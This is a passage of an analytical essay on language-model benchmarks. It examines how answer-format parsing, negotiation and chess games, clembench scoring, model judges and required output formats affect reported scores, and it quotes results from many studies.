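There is good evidence that a high score in the base game requires no communication, because GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 32B both succeeded far more often than chance when playing alone. A buyer who wants a negotiating agent that listens to the other side can't rely on this score.

Success rates of 80 percent in two groups of ten games don't establish that communication makes no difference, because the true rates could differ by up to about 34 points in either direction. Eight successes in ten games have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 44 to 97 percent. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini in the same six-party game with the same steps in the prompt, and it succeeded in 55 percent of 20 games. That result is compatible with the 80 percent from ten games, but also with the lone model doing better than the group.

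The solo games contain even less information than their number suggests, because they are closer to one answer repeated ten times than to ten separate tests. The models ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes them choose the most likely next word each time. Six-player games still differ because the parties speak in a random order, but a solo game has only one speaker, so Qwen always gave the same answer. GPT-4o mini's solo games probably differed only because OpenAI's servers don't return exactly the same text every time.

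An appendix to the same study contains a counterexample. With a fuller set of reasoning steps in the prompt, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 70 percent of games with partners and 30 percent alone. When playing alone, it proposed a passing deal at some point in nine of ten games, but in most of them it ended with a different one. Partners may have helped it stay with a good compromise, although a gap of four games in ten could easily be due to chance. Qwen 2.5 32B succeeded in every game with this prompt, with or without partners. In a version with greedy players, it succeeded in 30 percent of games with partners and never alone. García and colleagues expected this because the description no longer matched how the parties would behave.

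They also compared Qwen with and without partners in the three additional games and found similar curves for the points its proposals earned. But Qwen succeeded with partners only 10 to 30 percent of the time in those games. At that level, similar curves mostly show that talking didn't help Qwen succeed, not that talking was unnecessary.

In the text, García and colleagues write that the lone model performs just as well as the group and that this disproves the benchmark's core claim. In the abstract of the published version, which also tests GPT-4, they describe the results as comparable "in many scenarios". The abstract's wording fits the evidence better. Partners also seemed to matter in the original study, where GPT-3.5 did better as the company when GPT-4 played the other parties.

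### Reasoning about parties that never speak

Abdelnabi and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but their own paper contains part of an answer. They describe each party's task as choosing, among the deals that meet its minimum, the one with the highest value of

$$f(\pi) = w_i S_i(\pi) + \sum_{j \neq i} w_j S_j^*(\pi)$$

where $\pi$ is a deal, $S_i$ is the party's own score and $S_j^*$ is its estimate of another party's score. The weights $w$ express how much it cares about each score. They note that the estimate can come from what the party has observed or from the other party's role in the story. A lone company that works out the League's wishes from its name and its worry about dolphins is therefore doing part of what they set out to test.

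The single-agent baseline can't show that a model can score well without this kind of reasoning, because the model still had the full description of the game and its prompt told it to think about the others' preferences. If it did, García and colleagues have shown that the reasoning works without conversation. That is a serious problem for a benchmark meant to measure communication, but a much smaller one for the claim that models can infer other people's interests.

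The middle-option strategy is a greater threat to that claim. It ignores every estimate $S_j^*$ and still passes three times out of four, or every time if the player checks its own total. So passing the base game doesn't require reasoning about the other parties, though a given model may still do it. The strategy can't satisfy all six parties, so unanimous deals are better evidence of such reasoning than deals that merely pass.

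The researchers could help to tell the two apart by giving the lone model the same score sheet with neutral labels in place of the parties' names and the descriptions of the options. If the model had been using the description, its success rate should fall toward 16 percent, the rate for a company that only adds up its own points. If it had been splitting the difference, it should keep succeeding until the researchers also shuffled the order of the options, hiding which ones were in the middle. Neither re-run included this test.

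## The view that following the format is part of the skill

A company that uses a language model to bargain with suppliers has to connect the model to other software. An ordering system reads the offer from a fixed place, such as a price field, and forwards it. If the field is empty, the supplier receives nothing, however well the model reasoned. On this view, an unreadable offer is a failure at the task, and the benchmark's parser stands in for the ordering system. Messick made a similar allowance for jobs that require both reading and subject knowledge.

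Manik and Wang apply this reasoning to mathematics and science questions. They compare open models as a buyer might, looking at memory use and speed as well as accuracy. The best setup in their study scores 0.776 overall and needs 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, while a smaller model from the same family scores 0.758 with 15 gigabytes. Many buyers would prefer the smaller one. Manik and Wang treat following the answer format as another practical property.

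### A model that rarely reached its final line

Manik and Wang's clearest case is Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model that reasons at length before it answers. They tested it on 238 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K. The instructions allowed at most four short steps and required a last line with four hash signs and the answer. The researchers tried three prompts: the plain question, the question with a request to think step by step, and a version with worked examples.

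| Prompt | Outputs with no readable answer | Strict accuracy (%) | Lenient accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 228 of 238 | 4.2 | 45.4 |
| Step by step | 234 of 238 | 0.8 | 44.5 |
| Worked examples | 232 of 238 | 2.1 | 50.8 |

The strict score counts only answers in the required form. For the lenient score, a second parser searches the whole output for a likely answer. Manik and Wang base their rankings on the strict score alone and use the lenient score to explain failures. They conclude that the model is unsuitable for such problems without adaptation, but add that its strict score is not a pure measure of its mathematical ability.

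Across the three prompts, the valid-response rate $v$ in the earlier formula is 20 in 714, or 2.8 percent. The strict scores correspond to 17 correct answers among those 20, so $q$ is 85 percent. This is higher than the best strict score of any model on these problems, 81.9 percent, but it doesn't show that Phi-4-Reasoning is the best at mathematics, because the few problems it finished were probably among the easiest. The lenient scores are a better guide, although a lenient parser can credit a number the model mentioned only in passing.

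The study's output limit probably caused many of these failures. On GSM8K, the program stopped every output after 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 2,000 characters of English. Phi-4-Reasoning's outputs averaged between 1,936 and 2,002 characters, so the model was probably still reasoning when the program cut it off. A company would try a higher limit before giving up on the model. But Qwen3-8B scored 81.9 percent under the same limit, and a buyer who pays by the token has good reason to prefer a model that finishes sooner. The strict score fairly measures usefulness only for buyers whose setup resembles the test's.

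### Games finished and games played well

The clembench benchmark (Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues, 2023), a collection of conversation games, also counts following the format as part of the skill but reports it separately. A program called the Game Master explains the rules to the players, checks the form of each reply and passes on the valid ones. In the word game Taboo, for example, one player describes a word without using it or certain related words. Each description has to start with "CLUE:" and each reply with "GUESS:". If a player still hasn't made a valid move after a set number of reminders, the Game Master aborts the game. The researchers concede that the program rejects even slight variations, but they preferred this to a program that has to interpret what a player meant.

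The benchmark reports the share of games that reached their end, called "% Played", and the average score in those games, called "Quality". It then multiplies the two:

$$\text{clemscore} = \frac{\%\text{Played} \times \text{Quality}}{100}$$

This is the earlier formula with $d = 0$, except that $v$ now counts whole games instead of single answers.

The multiplication prevents one lucky game from deciding the ranking. In a variant of the word-guessing game Wordle, the open model Falcon 40B finished only one of its 30 games but happened to guess the word on its first try, so its Quality was 100. GPT-4 finished all 30 games with a Quality of 49. Falcon would have ranked above GPT-4 on Quality alone, but its product is 3.3 and GPT-4's is 49.

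Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026), in *Language Equality has a Price*, ran 14 of these games in 30 languages with recent models. These are the English results:

| Model | % Played | Quality | clemscore |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 93.6 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.1 | 89.6 | 84.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 91.9 | 74.2 | 68.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 88.4 | 74.3 | 65.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.1 | 74.3 | 64.8 |
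| Qwen3.6-35B | 83.9 | 66.3 | 55.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 79.5 | 68.7 | 54.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 75.1 | 67.5 | 50.6 |
| Apertus-1.5-8B | 53.4 | 40.1 | 21.4 |

Qwen3.6 scores 0.839 × 66.3 = 55.6, and Mistral-Large-3 scores 0.795 × 68.7 = 54.6. Qwen therefore ranks higher, although Mistral played better in the games it finished. The gap is too small to mean much, because each model played the games only once in each language and Hakimov and colleagues give no estimate of random variation.

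Nemotron, GLM and DeepSeek have practically the same Quality, so their order depends entirely on how often they finished. Nemotron comes third in this table but 91st on LMArena, a website where users vote for the answer they prefer. Someone who needs an agent to complete a long exchange without supervision might reasonably trust this table more. But the table doesn't show that Nemotron plays better than GLM.

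People seem to have little trouble with these rules. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) reports that human players finished every game in a test of four early games, with an average Quality of about 87. The best model at the time, o3-mini, scored 82 on the same games. This supports the view that the format is reasonable to ask for. The format also matters less for the strongest models now, since GPT-5.4 loses only about two points to unfinished games. Apertus, a small open model, loses almost half of its possible score that way.

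### Forfeits in chess

Chess has an exact notation and fixed rules, and a program can check both. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had each model play 30 games as Black against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. The model can retrieve the board, retrieve a list of legal moves, or make a move by writing its start and end squares, such as e7e5. It loses the game if it fails to give a valid command in three attempts at any step, or fails to make a move within ten steps.

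| Model | Forfeited (%) | Checkmated (%) | Drawn (%) | Won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 reasoning models | 24.4 | 0.0 | 30.2 | 45.4 |
| Average of 29 other models | 71.9 | 2.8 | 24.6 | 0.7 |
| o3 (medium effort) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 36.7 | 0.0 | 53.3 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0.0 | 3.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 6.7 | 90.0 | 3.3 |

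Kolasani and colleagues label the forfeits as a percentage of losses, but each row adds up to 100 only if the forfeits are a percentage of all games. If so, forfeits caused every loss by the reasoning models and about 96 percent of the losses by the others. The averages leave out more than ten models that scored zero, often because they couldn't follow the instructions. All these models date from 2024 and 2025. The newer clembench results suggest that the best models of 2026 would forfeit less often, although a chess game has far more turns than a round of Taboo.

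Forfeits were this common even though the rules allow three attempts at each step. Under that rule, a model that gives a valid command 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get through 40 steps about 96 percent of the time. A model that forfeits most of its games is therefore probably repeating the same mistake or using up its steps without moving. Either fault is more serious than an occasional slip and would cause trouble in most real systems.

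The way the game presents its commands also affects the score. In one ablation, the researchers put the board and the legal moves directly into the prompt, so that the model only had to choose a move. The score of o4-mini at low reasoning effort rose from 73.3 to 96.7 percent, on a scale where 50 means as many wins as losses. The rules of chess and the opponent were the same in both versions. The higher score is a better measure of how well the model plays chess, while the lower one is more relevant to an agent that has to request information for itself.

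### Unreadable, illegal and bad moves

A model can forfeit a chess game by giving a move that is unreadable or illegal. A move is unreadable if the parser can't extract it, as when Black writes "pawn to e5" instead of e7e5. It is illegal if the parser can read it but the rules forbid it, as with e7e4, because a pawn can't advance three squares. A bad move is readable and legal but weakens the player's position. Kolasani and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it lowers the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. By that measure, 31.3 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's moves were blunders, compared with 4.2 percent for o4-mini at medium effort.

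Moves that the game's program can't read are the weakest evidence about reasoning. In an early clembench game, one player describes a picture made of characters, giving one instruction per turn, and the other tries to draw it. GPT-4 finished 77.5 percent of these games and GPT-3.5 finished 97.5 percent. Chalamalasetti and colleagues found that in some of GPT-4's failures, it had written the instructions for several turns in one message. A human partner could have followed that message. GPT-4 scored 89 for Quality in the games it finished, compared with 60 for GPT-3.5.

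Illegal moves are harder to classify. In one of the Wordle games, GPT-4 had to guess a five-letter word and guessed "screen", adding that it has five letters. The tags were correct and the parser could read the guess, but GPT-4 had miscounted, which most people would call a reasoning error, even if a minor one. Similarly, a chess player who tries to move a piece through another has lost track of the board, and keeping track of the board is a large part of playing chess. A benchmark that treats such moves as formatting errors would make the model look better than it is.

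But an illegal move doesn't always show ignorance of the rules. In LLM Chess, the model can ask for the legal moves, so an illegal move may only mean that it didn't use the list. Kolasani and colleagues also ran games without the list, and Grok 3 Mini's score at low effort fell from 61.7 to 36.7 percent, which suggests that it had relied on the list to stay within the rules. The score of o4-mini rose from 73.3 to 86.7 percent, although with 30 games per setting that gain could be chance.

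Both benchmarks combine unreadable and illegal moves in their headline numbers. In clembench, a missing "CLUE:" and an invalid five-letter guess can each abort a game. But Kolasani and colleagues record failed moves and invalid commands separately within each game, so they have most of the data needed to report two kinds of forfeit.

### Keeping offers apart from talk

In a negotiation, it can be hard to tell whether someone has made an offer. Suppose a seller writes, "These usually go for $95, and I might consider $80 if you collect it today." A parser could read this as an offer of $95, an offer of $80 or no offer. A human buyer could misread it in the same way, so making a clear commitment is part of negotiating well and not only a convenience for programmers.

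*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* avoids the problem by separating messages from binding offers. A buyer and a seller bargain over one item for up to ten rounds, each with a secret limit on the price. They act through structured commands that the simulator carries out. One command makes a binding offer at a stated price, another accepts or rejects the other side's offer, and a third sends an ordinary message. Other commands let them look up past prices, wait or walk away. The seller in the example could send its sentence as a message without committing to anything, then offer $80 with a separate command.

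With this design, the program doesn't need to extract prices from prose, and the model can phrase its arguments freely. It should also prevent leaks of private plans like those in the six-party game, because the other side sees only the text that the model passes to the message command. The researchers compare the commands to the forms and programming interfaces of real trading platforms, so the deployment argument applies more directly to them than to tags invented for a benchmark.

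The design still requires some formatting skill. The model must write each command in correct code and can use at most three per turn. A model that bargains well in conversation but writes faulty code would still fail, and having to write code might also affect how well it bargains.

Correct commands don't guarantee sensible deals either. In scenarios where no price could suit both sides, GPT-4.1 as the seller accepted a price below its own limit in 2.3 percent of negotiations, and o3 never did. The prompt forbids such deals, but the simulator treats them as legal moves and carries them out.

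These deals also show a weakness in counting every unreadable offer as the worst possible result. Walking away is worth zero, and selling below the limit is worth less than zero, so an unreadable offer that ends the talks does less damage than a correctly formatted one that leads to a sale below the limit. In clembench, by contrast, an aborted game adds nothing to the score, so it can never count for more than a finished one.

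### What a combined score hides

The main objection to a combined score is that, as noted earlier, it can't show which skill is missing. LLM Chess, for example, ranks models by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{games}}\right) + \frac{1}{2}$$

DeepSeek-R1 won 7 games, drew 5 and forfeited 18, for a score of 31.7 percent. Qwen2.5-Max won none, drew 29 and lost 1, for a score of 48.3 percent. Yet DeepSeek-R1 won 7 of the 12 games it finished, while Qwen2.5-Max couldn't checkmate a random opponent in 30 games. For a model like DeepSeek-R1, adding a second model to handle the commands might solve most of the problem. Kolasani and colleagues report signs that pairing a strong reasoner with a model that follows instructions well can help.

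Defenders of the view can reply that a benchmark may publish the parts along with the total, as both of these do. But these benchmarks don't always publish the parts where they would be most useful. Clembench includes a negotiation game, Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide a set of items that they value differently. Hakimov and colleagues give only the combined score for individual games. For the English version of Deal or No Deal, it is 48 for Qwen3.6 and 47 for Mistral-Large-3. The clembench team publishes its game transcripts, so other researchers could work out the two parts.

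Even separate numbers need care, because a low completion rate can result from a parsing problem. In a game where one player describes an item for the other to pick out, GPT-5.4 scored 100 in most languages, including Maltese, but 3 in Irish and 10 in Lithuanian, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97 in both. GPT-5.4's average completion rate across the 14 games in Irish was 92.9 percent, about what it would be if the model had failed to complete one game every time and always completed the other 13. Hakimov and colleagues attribute a few near-zero completion rates to parsing rather than lack of ability, a problem that a company would address by correcting its parser before replacing the model.

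A fault in the game files can also lower the Quality score. In Clean Up, a game about sorting objects, GPT-5.4 scored 99 or 100 in 28 languages but only 5 in Spanish and Portuguese. None of the other eight models scored above 3 in either language. GPT-5.4 finished more than 99 percent of its Spanish and Portuguese games across all games, so it must have completed nearly all of its Clean Up games in those languages. The translated game files are the likely cause of the low scores, but the two published numbers make the result look like poor play.

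## How many recorded failures are failures to read the answer?

Parsing errors are easiest to count on question benchmarks, because each question has a known correct answer. If the scoring program can't read an output, a person or a second model can check whether the answer was right. In a negotiation game, a researcher would first have to decide which deal the output should count as.

*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) made this check for 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. Each prompt asked the model to finish with "Final answer:" and its answer. The researchers then searched for that phrase with a regular expression, a search pattern for text. To find out which answers were actually correct, they had a larger model compare each output with the stored answer. Eleven people labeled 3,212 of the same outputs and agreed with the larger model 97.5 percent of the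 time.

### Unreadable answers and lost points

The share of unreadable answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. In this selection, the last column divides the lost accuracy by the share of unreadable answers to give the fraction of those answers that were correct.

| Model | Benchmark | Unreadable (%) | Accuracy lost to unreadable answers (points) | Unreadable answers that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
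| Llama 3 70B | GSM8K, grade-school math | 25.4 | 24.2 | 95 |
| Llama 3 70B | MATH, competition problems | 92.1 | 71.5 | 78 |
| Llama 3 70B | AIME 2024, harder competition problems | 100.0 | 33.3 | 33 |
| OLMo 3 32B | GPQA, graduate-level science | 51.1 | 22.3 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 27B | AIME 2024 | 33.3 | 3.3 | 10 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | ARC-Challenge, school science | 97.6 | 28.2 | 29 |

Llama 3 70B solved most of the MATH problems but got almost no credit because the parser could not read its answers. Its larger size didn't help, since the parser failed on only 18.5 percent of the 8B version's answers. EuroLLM 1.7B's answers were unreadable even more often, but a better parser would hardly change what we can conclude about the model from its score. Its 29 percent on ARC-Challenge is close to what guessing would earn, since most questions have four options.

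A high rate of unreadable answers doesn't mean that a model's true score is much higher than its recorded one. Qwen 3 32B's answers were unreadable on about 20 percent of questions across five math benchmarks, but this lowered its score by 2.6 points, because only about one in eight of those answers was correct. The researchers stopped every output after 2,048 tokens, so many of the others were probably unfinished.

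A program can also find a correct answer and still mark it wrong, for example because the model wrote "2.00" and the stored answer is "2$". Gemma 3 27B kept to the format on practically every question about a text passage, yet it lost 28.7 points on them. Such losses often occurred because a model's answer was wordier than the stored one. Qwen 3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions, only 0.5 of them to unreadable answers, and fell about 18 places in a ranking of 36 models. An audit that only counted unreadable answers would have missed nearly all of these losses. Such mismatches should be less of a problem in games, because a move like "A2, B2, C2" comes from a short fixed list.

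### The same model in different software

In *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025) tested six open models with the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program that sends questions to models and scores the replies. The harness failed to parse more than 90 percent of Phi-4's answers on GPQA. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests, the parsing failure rate for the 14B Phi-4 model on GPQA was 0.9 percent.

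The harness had sent the questions without Phi-4's chat template, the markers that show a model where the user's message begins and ends. Without them, Phi-4 tended to return nothing. No parser can recover an answer from an empty output, and we can infer very little from the failure about Phi-4's knowledge of science or its ability to follow a format.

Other models had milder versions of the problem. The harness couldn't parse more than 40 percent of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 30 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's, but only 2 to 5 percent for the Qwen models. Extra formatting instructions lowered the rates for Gemma and Llama to between 15 and 20 percent. With the right templates and a better parser, the rates for most models fell below 10 percent. A failure rate therefore depends on the harness as well as the model, and it may not hold under a different harness.

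The largest correction of this kind took place on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face. Its math section had 1,324 hard problems, and models had to end each answer with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Users noticed the problem first. In the forum thread *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, SandInTheDunes asked why the model had done so badly in math. The leaderboard team replied that such models didn't follow the format shown in the examples.

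Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average model got credit for 61 more problems, or 4.66 points, when the company replaced the old parser and re-scored all 3,751 models. Scores more than doubled for the Qwen family and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, because these models usually put their answers in a LaTeX box that the old parser couldn't read. The top 20 in math changed substantially. On the overall leaderboard, which combines several kinds of tasks, the top four stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

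Part of this gain came from fixing faults in the old program that were unrelated to the models' formatting. The program didn't accept 0.333333 as equal to 1/3, and it read one correctly presented equation as 0.

### Looking for the answer in more places

The easiest remedy is a more lenient parser. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, built one that first looks for the boxed answer the prompt requested. If there is none, it looks for a phrase such as "The answer is", then for code blocks or other formatted text, and finally applies rules of thumb for the task. They report that it extracts an answer 98.7 percent of the time.

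The later steps are more likely to pick up the wrong text. A model that runs out of space may have just repeated a number from the question, so Srivastava and colleagues added a check for this. Lenient scoring, like Manik and Wang's scoring of Phi-4-Reasoning, carries the same risk.

A low rate of unreadable answers is also weaker evidence than it seems. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports a rate below 0.1 percent on GSM8K, but its parser's last rule takes the final standalone number in the text. Almost any attempt at a math problem contains a number, so this rule will nearly always find one, whether or not the model meant it as its answer. *ABCD* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, picks an answer at random when its parser finds none, so some unreadable answers get credit by luck.

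A parser can also recognize one answer more easily than another. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether a run of earlier "no" or "yes" verdicts influences a model's next verdict. Its first parser detected "no" more readily than "yes", which made the measured effect smaller than with a corrected one. A negotiation parser that recognized acceptances better than refusals would similarly distort the results.

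### Using a second model to read the answer

Yan and colleagues had the tested model answer a multiple-choice question in free text, without seeing the options. A second model received this answer and the options, but not the question, and picked the option that fit best. They instructed the second model not to solve the problem itself. This method eliminated parsing failures.

To check the second model, they gave it correct explanations written by human experts for the GPQA questions. It chose the right option between 95.5 and 99.3 percent of the time, depending on the model. This shows that it can follow a good explanation, but not that it would follow a bad one without correcting it.

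On ARC-Challenge, the three smallest models gained between 5.5 and 7.3 points when Phi-4 matched their free text to an option instead of the models doing it themselves. Phi-4 may have been better at reading the text, but it may also have repaired wrong answers, since four options and a confused explanation often reveal what the question was. If so, the method makes weak models look better than they are. Yan and colleagues found that it narrows the gap between the best and worst model on the hardest GPQA questions from 37.4 points to as little as 12.1. They conclude that standard tests exaggerate the differences between models, but repaired answers would also narrow the gap. Giving the matching model deliberately wrong explanations, and counting how often it still chose the right option, would help to distinguish better reading from repair.

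The risk is probably greater when the second model also sees the question, as in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), than when it only has to copy out what the first model wrote. *LogicSkills* (2026) audited 100 extractions of this second kind and found one clear error, in which the tested model had changed its answer partway through and the extractor kept the old version. Negotiators often change their offers, so this error could be more common in games. People reviewed only 15 of the 100 extractions, and another model checked the rest.

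*Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) handles the remaining errors well. It compared a sample of extractions with human readings, found that the extractor was right 95 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the task, and used the errors in that sample to correct the scores for the full set.

### Trained judges and retries

A judge extracts an answer and also decides whether it is correct. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small judge, with 210 million parameters, on about a million examples, each containing a question, a model's answer, the stored answer and a label for whether the two answers matched. The table shows how often each method gave the right verdict.

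| Method | Multiple choice (%) | Questions about a passage (%) | Math (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | 88.8 | 73.0 | 87.3 |
| Regular expression, with the judge for unreadable answers | 90.5 | 75.2 | 89.9 |
| Judge for every answer | 97.7 | 89.2 | 93.9 |

Using the judge only for unreadable answers brings a small improvement, because most of the errors occur after the program has found an answer.

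Judges sometimes reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. When Yan and colleagues showed judges correct expert explanations with the right answers, some judges accepted only about two-thirds of them. In another example, a judge approved a wrong free-text answer. Long outputs are a particular problem because they may mention several possible answers, including the right one. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues say this caused 22 percent of the disagreements between people and the model that produced their labels.

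A judge of this type also needs a stored answer to compare against, and a negotiation has none. For games, the useful remedies recover the move from the model's output and score it by the game's rules.

Retries avoid the problem of interpretation because the model itself provides a readable answer. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how models update probabilities, sends the same prompt once more after an unreadable reply and records a missing value if the second reply is also unreadable. But a retry gives the model another chance at the task as well as the format. Model A from the earlier example gives readable answers 60 percent of the time, and 80 percent of those are right. If the attempts are independent, one retry raises its readable share to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.84 and its score from 0.48 to 0.67. Scores are therefore not comparable between models given different numbers of retries.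 A model that makes the same formatting mistake every time gains nothing from a retry unless the program reports the mistake to it.

### Counting, excluding or bounding

Some answers will remain unreadable after all this, and researchers have to decide how to count them. If they count them as wrong, Model A scores 0.48. If they exclude them, it scores 0.80. They can also report the lowest and highest success rates that the data allow:

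$$v q \;\le\; \text{true success rate} \;\le\; v q + (1 - v)$$

Counting every unreadable answer as wrong gives Model A a lower bound of 0.48, and counting every one as right gives it an upper bound of 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88. Model B's score of 0.55 lies between these bounds, so the data don't show which model is better.

Excluding unreadable answers gives a single success rate, but that rate is accurate only if the unreadable answers are correct as often as the readable ones. Suppose Model A answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. All of its easy answers are readable, and 46 are correct. Only 10 of its hard answers are readable, and 2 of those are correct. Exclusion drops the other 40 hard questions, so the model scores 48 out of 60, or 80 percent. If a fifth of the 40 unreadable answers are also correct, that adds 8 correct answers, and the true success rate is 56 percent.

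Real models show this pattern. Qwen 3 32B's answers were unreadable on 0.6 percent of GSM8K problems, 6.3 percent of MATH problems and 50 percent of AIME 2024 problems. Excluding unreadable answers also means each model is graded on a different set of questions.

*Auditing the Judge* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B's error rate on MATH was 31.2 percent when solutions it hadn't finished within the output limit were excluded, and 37.1 percent when they were counted as wrong. Tripling the limit let the model finish many of these solutions, but 37 percent of them still exceeded it, and the model might never have stopped on those.

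Bounds are most useful when they show whether missing data could overturn a conclusion. Temkit excluded the 7.09 percent of replies that the parser couldn't read and found that earlier verdicts shifted later ones by 0.17 standard deviations. If every unreadable reply had gone against this result, the shift would have been about 0.03, and if every one had supported it, 0.32. The effect has the same direction at both bounds, but its size is very uncertain even with so few replies missing.

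The same calculation applies to the six-party negotiation game. If Qwen 2.5 1.5B succeeded in three of its four readable games, as García and colleagues' figures suggest, its true success rate over the ten games was between 30 and 90 percent. For Llama 3.1 8B, with one unreadable game and apparently four successes, the range is 40 to 50 percent. These ranges don't include the uncertainty from playing only ten games.

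Readers can work out bounds if a study reports unreadable answers separately. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026), a comparison of small models on math problems, sorts responses into correct answers, wrong answers, answers it couldn't extract and technical failures. It counts the last three as incorrect but reports the number of each, so readers can score them differently.

### A long task with few formatting failures

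Unreadable answers don't explain every collapse in performance. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total, then report the total between answer tags. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

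Missing tags and invalid numbers, which the researchers tracked separately, affected only about 10 percent of samples. Qwen3 8B did worse because it wrote its working inside the tags, as in "39 + 51 = 90", which the rules forbade. Some Gemma models failed late in the task because they ran out of room for text. When the Qwen models could reason before answering, formatting failures became negligible.

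Even a 10 percent failure rate can add up over many turns, as it does in long games. A separate experiment therefore gives better evidence that the models were losing track of the total. The researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with correctly formatted ones, some of them wrong. The more wrong totals the conversation contained, the worse the model did on later turns. The format was the same throughout, so it can't explain the difference.

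### Current frontier models

The strongest models now rarely produce output that a program can't parse when the instructions are clear. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models know when to act on a request, ask a question or propose changing a requirement, in tasks such as helping a group choose an apartment. In a comparison of three sets of output instructions, all 6,480 of GPT-6-Astra's responses could be parsed, and parsing failures were rare for Claude 5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

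But one mismatch can ruin a whole test. In another part of the study, Gemini put its answer inside a code fence (the marks that chat programs use to display code) in 501 of 540 first responses. The parser accepted only bare JSON and rejected all 501, so Gemini could complete at most 7 percent of the tasks, however good its answers were.

Tight token limits may also make answers unreadable. Temkit asked for a yes-or-no verdict and cut replies off after 100 tokens. The unreadable replies came mainly from Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote malformed answers or long, conditional ones. Some of these may have contained no clear verdict.

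Results can have narrow bounds and still be affected by formatting problems. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a test of image recognition, gives bounds of 51.4 to 51.6 percent for a GPT model because only one of 500 responses was missing. These bounds cover only technical failures. The study counts invalid responses as wrong in both bounds, so a formatting problem would not widen the range.

A response that parses can still fail if the answer isn't in the field the program checks. Under Li and colleagues' original instructions, GPT-6-Astra chose the right kind of response in 92.6 percent of cases, but only 50.8 percent passed the full check. It recognized all 720 requests that required a change, but all 720 responses failed because the field for the resulting action was missing or empty. Some responses put the action in a different field, and the instructions hadn't consistently specified where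 it should go. With explicit instructions, 94.4 percent of responses passed. A negotiation benchmark that reported only its share of valid JSON would not detect this error.

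## Does having to use a format weaken the reasoning itself?

A required format can also weaken a model's reasoning even when its answers are readable. Suppose that in free text, the ferry company's model would have accounted for the cooperative's concern about its moorings. When it has to fill in tags, it skips this step and proposes the inner harbor. The program records a bad move, and a better parser can't correct this because the deal was already read correctly. In the earlier formula, this lowers $q$, the success rate on readable answers, and leaves the valid-response rate $v$ unchanged.

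*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) defines the tax as a model's performance in free text minus its performance in a required format. Researchers have proposed three causes: the instructions that ask for the format, the software that enforces it, and the model's limited capacity to reason and format at the same time.

### The dispute of 2024

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared five models' performance in free text, JSON and two similar formats. They used a second model to extract the answers so that small formatting errors would not affect the scores. When the task was to join the last letters of four names, Llama 3 8B's accuracy was 38 percentage points lower in JSON than in free text, although only 0.15 percent of its JSON outputs failed to parse. In JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON, GPT-3.5 put the answer before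 the reasoning every time, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. On classification tasks, models did about as well in JSON mode as in free text, and sometimes better.

Some of the losses probably had more to do with answers that could not be parsed than with weaker reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku scored 87 percent on grade-school math when told only to answer in JSON, and 23 percent when also told which fields to use. About 60 percent of its JSON outputs on these problems had parsing errors, which could account for most of the drop.

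The best-known rebuttal came from .txt, a company that makes software for structured output. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt found that one of the JSON prompts included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't name a tool, list any fields or mention JSON. With his new prompt, which included a worked example, Llama 3 8B scored 77 percent on the last-letter task when the software enforced JSON and 73 percent when it didn't. With 150 questions, the difference is about six answers and could be chance. Kurt's test is good evidence that poor prompts caused the collapse, but much weaker evidence for his claim that structure improves performance.

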